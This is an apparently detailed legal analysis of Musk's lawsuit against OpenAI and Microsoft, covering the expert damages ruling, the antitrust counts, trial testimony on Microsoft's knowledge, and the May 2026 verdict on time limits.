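OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California to keep Wazzan's estimates from the jury. They said he had used no accepted method and had picked whichever factors suited Musk. She refused in March 2026. She had to decide whether his method was reliable enough for jurors to hear, regardless of whether she agreed with his estimates. She found that he had explained why each factor mattered and had drawn on financial literature and his own experience of funding startups. She reasoned that an unusual case could justify an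 unusual method, and that the jury should weigh the complaint about how he chose his factors.

Microsoft also objected that Wazzan had not calculated how much of Microsoft's gain came from its own alleged misconduct and how much from OpenAI's. It argued that a jury could not use a combined figure to determine what Microsoft owed. Musk replied that Wazzan did not need to separate the two because a party that aids and abets a breach is liable for the breach itself.

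Gonzalez Rogers agreed with Musk. She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Torts, under which a helper is liable for harm that its help contributed to. She also found *American Master Lease* instructive. In that case, the defendants had bought stock in a company whose founders had betrayed the plaintiff, and the court held that the defendants could be required to give up their profit on the stock. Microsoft had likewise bought into a business whose leaders, according to Musk, were breaching their duty to him.

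This was a serious loss for Microsoft because it could no longer insist that Musk trace each dollar of profit to a particular act of assistance. But the law still limited disgorgement to profit attributable to the underlying wrong. Wazzan had assumed, as damages experts may, that a wrong had occurred and had caused the gains, so Musk would have had to prove both with other evidence. Microsoft could also tell jurors that its own money and computers had produced much of the value, and they could accept as much or as little of Wazzan's estimate as they liked. The judge said Musk could not recover the same money twice, but left the issue of double counting until after the trial.

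### The antitrust claims

Microsoft's motion did not cover the antitrust claims, in which Musk's side accuses Microsoft and OpenAI of suppressing competition in generative AI. The January 2026 order lists antitrust and competition counts as remaining for phase two.

| Count | Law | What the law targets |
|---|---|---|
| VIII | Sherman Act, section 1 | Agreements that unreasonably restrain trade |
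| IX | Sherman Act, section 2 | Monopolising a market or attempting to |
| X | California's Cartwright Act | Restraints of trade, under state law |
| XI | California's Unfair Practices Act | Selling below cost to injure competitors |
| XII | Clayton Act, section 3 | Sales on condition that the buyer avoid a competitor's goods |
| XIII | California's Cartwright Act | The same kind of condition, under state law |
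| XIV | Clayton Act, section 7 | Acquisitions, including partial stakes, that may substantially lessen competition |

Phase two also includes claims for unfair competition (Count XVI) and false advertising (Count XVII), along with OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk.

The best-known allegation, which concerns OpenAI's October 2024 funding round, is that OpenAI and Microsoft told investors not to fund competitors such as xAI. Musk and xAI call this a group boycott, in which businesses combine to cut a rival off from something it needs, in this case capital. Altman denied the allegation under oath. He said OpenAI had told certain investors only that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in competitors.

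Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found little support for the boycott allegation when she refused a preliminary injunction in March 2025. The plaintiffs relied mainly on three news articles and had no sworn statement from any investor. She was especially doubtful about Microsoft's role. The articles mentioned Microsoft only in passing, and she held that being a major investor in OpenAI does not show that it agreed to a boycott. She also noted that xAI had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors.

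She made these findings before the parties had exchanged much evidence, so they did not end the claim. But she held that Musk could not bring it personally, because any injury from a boycott would be xAI's. She also dismissed a claim about overlapping boards. Reid Hoffman had sat on both companies' boards until March 2023, and Deannah Templeton, a Microsoft employee, had attended OpenAI's board meetings as a nonvoting observer until July 2024. Both had left by the time Musk's side brought the claim, and the judge saw no evidence that either arrangement would resume.

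Microsoft's motion did not cover the antitrust claims because Gonzalez Rogers had left them for phase two. In March 2025 she thought the whole case was unlikely to be ready for trial before 2027 or 2028, but she saw a public interest in deciding sooner whether OpenAI could lawfully convert. The two sides then proposed different lists of claims for phase one, and she adopted OpenAI's list.

The jury's finding in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late over his donations did not decide the antitrust claims. Timing is hardly a problem for the claim about the alleged boycott, since Musk and xAI brought the antitrust claims only weeks after the funding round. But the trial may have hurt these claims, because the judge remarked afterwards that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026). That is most damaging to the monopolisation claim, because a company with many competitors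 will usually struggle to monopolise a market. An agreement to deny a rival investment could still be unlawful in a competitive industry, but xAI would need the evidence of an agreement that it lacked in 2025.

In late May, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that a motion to dismiss the remaining claims was pending. Musk had meanwhile asked for permission to appeal before the rest of the case was finished, and OpenAI opposed the request. *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* (Swift and Wilts, 2026) reports that in July Musk won an order that could lead the court to consider the antitrust claims. Swift and Wilts thought it unclear whether the claims would get far, given the judge's scepticism and the defence Microsoft presented at trial.

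## The surviving claim at trial

The trial began in Oakland on 27 April 2026, with Microsoft defending a single claim. Musk had narrowed his case against OpenAI shortly before, and the claim against Microsoft had changed slightly in form.

### What the jurors had to decide

In an April filing, OpenAI (2026) still listed fraud and constructive fraud among the four claims it expected to face at trial. Musk dropped both, leaving breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The January order had described the claim against Microsoft as aiding and abetting a breach of fiduciary duty, but Courthouse News later described it as aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust. Musk seems to have stopped relying on the California fundraising statute against Microsoft, so his claim depended on the trust alone.

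Musk offered messages from 2015 as evidence that he had created a charitable trust. When Altman asked him to give $30 million over five years, Musk replied, "Let's discuss governance. This is critical," and added that he did not want to fund something that went in the wrong direction. Weeks later, Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit that would develop AI safely and distribute it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). Musk's side argued that in this exchange he had attached a condition to his gifts.

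Gonzalez Rogers gave the jurors an example of a gift that creates a trust: money for a hospital's research on a particular disease, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026). Her example in January had been money for medical research in general. The narrower example probably made Musk's case against Microsoft harder, because he might now have to show that Microsoft knew of a purpose more specific than OpenAI's advertised mission, and Microsoft had taken no part in the 2015 exchange.

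The nine jurors who heard the case served only as an advisory jury, probably because the remaining claims were of a kind that judges traditionally decide themselves. Gonzalez Rogers had said she was likely to follow the verdict, and she planned to decide any remedies alone.

### Testimony about what Microsoft knew

Microsoft's lawyers said little for most of the three weeks. Cohen told Litigation Daily that Microsoft had almost nothing to add about OpenAI's founding or Musk's departure. He thought the only relevant questions about those events were whether Microsoft had taken part and whether the witness had ever told Microsoft about them. For the rest, he relied largely on Scott, Nadella and Wetter.

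Scott testified on 13 May about his March 2018 email, in which he had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He said he was asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue those plans, not raising bigger questions about its mission. OpenAI had recently left Microsoft's Azure cloud for Google's, and he worried that the talks would be "a big distraction", GeekWire reported. The donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the LinkedIn co-founder and Microsoft director, not Musk.

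Scott also said he got an answer of sorts later in 2018, at a dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He learned there that Hoffman was investing in OpenAI's new for-profit entity and joining the nonprofit's board. He also heard about the capped-profit structure, which he called "surprising and interesting".

This was a reasonable explanation of the email. If the donor Scott was worried about had put money into the for-profit, Scott had good reason to stop worrying. But Scott had written about donors in the plural, as Gonzalez Rogers did in her January ruling, and Hoffman's approval did not show what the others thought. The dinner also weakened another Microsoft argument, that the company was not around when OpenAI formed the for-profit subsidiary. Microsoft had not yet invested, but its chief technology officer knew about the structure months before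 OpenAI announced it.

Scott was less convincing under cross-examination. He had testified that when he wrote the email he did not know whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. Musk's lawyer showed him an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed he had received it. Sharing research openly isn't quite the same as releasing software as open source, so both statements can be true. Still, Scott's email had described OpenAI as "an open effort", and openness was one of the two conditions Musk said he had attached to his money.

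The lawyer also asked whether Microsoft had checked specifically for compliance with nonprofit law. Scott did not know, because other people had handled the legal work. His answer left Microsoft's account of its diligence incomplete, but that gap probably could not have won the case for Musk. Jurors would have had to infer that Microsoft avoided checking because it already knew what it would find.

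Wetter, the corporate development executive, testified that Microsoft's normal due diligence had found "no conditions related to Elon Musk". It was unlikely to find any even if they existed, because much of Musk's evidence of conditions was in private messages with OpenAI's founders, and OpenAI had assured Microsoft in writing that the deals would violate no third party's rights. The result supports Microsoft's claim that it did not know of any conditions, and gives some support to OpenAI's position that none existed.

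Wetter's testimony on control was more useful to Musk. He acknowledged that Microsoft had at one point contributed 98 percent of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit entity, compared with the 85 percent mentioned in the January order, and that it held effective approval rights over major transactions. Microsoft had never rejected a request. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft therefore controlled the conversion and went ahead despite Scott's early doubts. Wetter also estimated Microsoft's total OpenAI-related spending, including infrastructure and hosting, at more than $100 billion, compared with about $9.5 billion in direct revenue up to March 2025.

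This evidence bears mainly on whether Microsoft gave substantial assistance. Microsoft did not contest that element in its motion but did at trial. Its lawyer Jay Jurata told Litigation Daily that the company had helped OpenAI succeed and had never done anything to breach a trust. Musk was objecting to the same deals that had made OpenAI successful, so this did little to answer him.

Microsoft's lawyers took Nadella through three milestones in the relationship with OpenAI and asked each time whether Musk had called to object. He said no each time, although Musk had his personal phone number. Jurata thought this was one of the two most memorable points of the trial. It was good evidence that Musk had never warned Microsoft directly. But Nadella knew by October 2020 that Musk was unhappy, because he discussed Musk's view of "closed openai" with colleagues that month. The harder question was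 whether he understood that Musk's complaint might rest on a legal right.

Musk's lawyers also raised Microsoft's role in restoring Altman and Brockman after their brief removal in November 2023. They argued that the episode showed the two men were dishonest and no longer served the charity, according to Law360. The episode did little to show what Microsoft knew when it invested $10 billion, because it had made that investment ten months earlier.

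### The September 2020 post

Microsoft's second defence was that Musk had sued too late. It relied on his September 2020 post calling OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft".

Microsoft had not argued in its motion that Musk brought this claim too late, although the post was already in the record. Waiting probably did Microsoft little harm, because Gonzalez Rogers would likely have left the argument for trial, as she did with OpenAI's.

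Under the judge's instructions, a claim was too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before a cut-off date that he could bring it. Piedmont Exedra reported the time limit for each claim, counted back from the day Musk sued.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Date of suit | Cut-off date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman, Brockman | 3 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2021 |
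| Unjust enrichment | The same, plus OpenAI's for-profit company | 2 years | 5 August 2024 | 5 August 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting a breach of charitable trust | Microsoft | 3 years | 14 November 2024 | 14 November 2021 |

Cohen referred to the post repeatedly and finished his closing argument by telling the jurors, "Just remember the tweet." If Musk knew enough to sue Microsoft when he wrote it, his deadline to sue passed in September 2023, about fourteen months before he added Microsoft to the case.

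Piedmont Exedra pointed out that the argument was awkward for every defendant, because they were saying both that Musk had known of his claims for years and that he had no legitimate claims. Microsoft had a further difficulty because its executives had discussed Musk's complaint within weeks of the post. If Musk could see in 2020 that Microsoft was helping OpenAI to betray its donors, a juror might wonder why Microsoft's executives could not. Microsoft could rely on a difference in the legal standards, since Musk's claim failed if he merely should have known of it, while Microsoft was liable only if it actually knew.

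Musk answered that the 2019 and 2021 investments had not seemed like a problem to him. He said the breach came with the 2023 deal, when the defendants "stole the charity". Steven Molo, who led Musk's trial team, called that deal a "horse of a different color". It gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and a greater share of OpenAI's profits.

Musk had little choice but to say this, because the first two investments came before the cut-off dates. But it damaged his claim against Microsoft, because he had earlier contended that all of Microsoft's investments assisted the breach. If the first two were unobjectionable, Microsoft could have done wrong only from 2023 onwards, and Scott's email and the October 2020 notes were evidence about a period when, on Musk's own account, he saw nothing wrong. The restructuring plan that Altman shared with Microsoft in February 2022 was the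 document that best fitted his new timeline.

The defendants, including Microsoft, also argued that OpenAI had spent Musk's donations years earlier. This argument supported the lateness defence and made it harder to explain how a 2023 deal could have misused his money.

### The verdict of 18 May 2026

The jury began deliberating on Monday 18 May and reached a unanimous verdict in less than two hours. The verdict form had eight questions, according to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026). The jurors answered two of them, as described by Chakraborty, in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*:

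- **Question 1:** they answered yes, the statute of limitations barred the claim for breach of charitable trust.
- **Question 3:** they answered yes, it also barred the claim for unjust enrichment.

The form instructed jurors who gave both answers to skip the remaining questions, so they did not consider whether Microsoft had aided and abetted a breach. They also did not reach two further defences, laches (an unreasonable delay that harms the defendant) and unclean hands (misconduct by the person suing).

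So the jury never decided what Microsoft knew, or whether the claim against Microsoft was late under the company's own cut-off date. The September 2020 post may well have influenced the jurors, since Musk was complaining about OpenAI as much as Microsoft, but they never answered the question Cohen had used the post to address.

It made practical sense for the Microsoft claim to fail along with the others. In 2020 Musk had publicly accused Microsoft of capturing OpenAI, so if he should have known of OpenAI's breach by August 2021, he could hardly say he was unaware of Microsoft's role by November 2021. Still, missing the deadline to sue does not establish that no breach occurred, so a helper could in principle remain liable after the deadline for suing the main wrongdoer has passed. Microsoft's largest investment also fell within the three years before Musk sued the company, and the jurors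 had no occasion to consider whether that investment should count separately.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims orally, including the one against Microsoft. "I've always said I would accept the jury's verdict," she said, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. She said that a "substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that a brief written ruling would follow.

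Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had breached a trust, as Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) pointed out. Musk complained that they had ruled "just on a calendar technicality", but the timing defence overlapped with the merits more than he suggested. Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told Litigation Daily that her side used largely the same evidence for both. OpenAI argued that Musk had known for years that it would need billions of dollars, and that he had himself pushed for a for-profit under his control. Jurors who believed this might also have doubted that he gave on condition that OpenAI stay a nonprofit, but their two answers do not show whether they did.

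### Musk's appeal

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Gonzalez Rogers suggested that an appeal would be difficult because whether he sued in time is a question of fact, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). Appeals judges usually defer to the trial court on such questions. Musk might do better with a legal objection, for example to the jury instructions or to the way the verdict form made the outcome for Microsoft depend on the outcome for OpenAI.

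He also needed the court's permission to appeal early. A losing party in federal court must normally wait until the judge has dealt with the whole case, and the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still unresolved. His request was pending when Litigation Daily published its interview with the defence lawyers on 22 May.

If the Ninth Circuit overturned the finding on timing on appeal, Microsoft would have no verdict on knowledge to rely on, and the January ruling that the evidence was strong enough for a jury would still stand. Microsoft could argue again that Musk sued too late under the November 2021 cut-off, which no jury has yet considered. If that failed, a court would have to decide whether to believe Scott, Nadella and Wetter.
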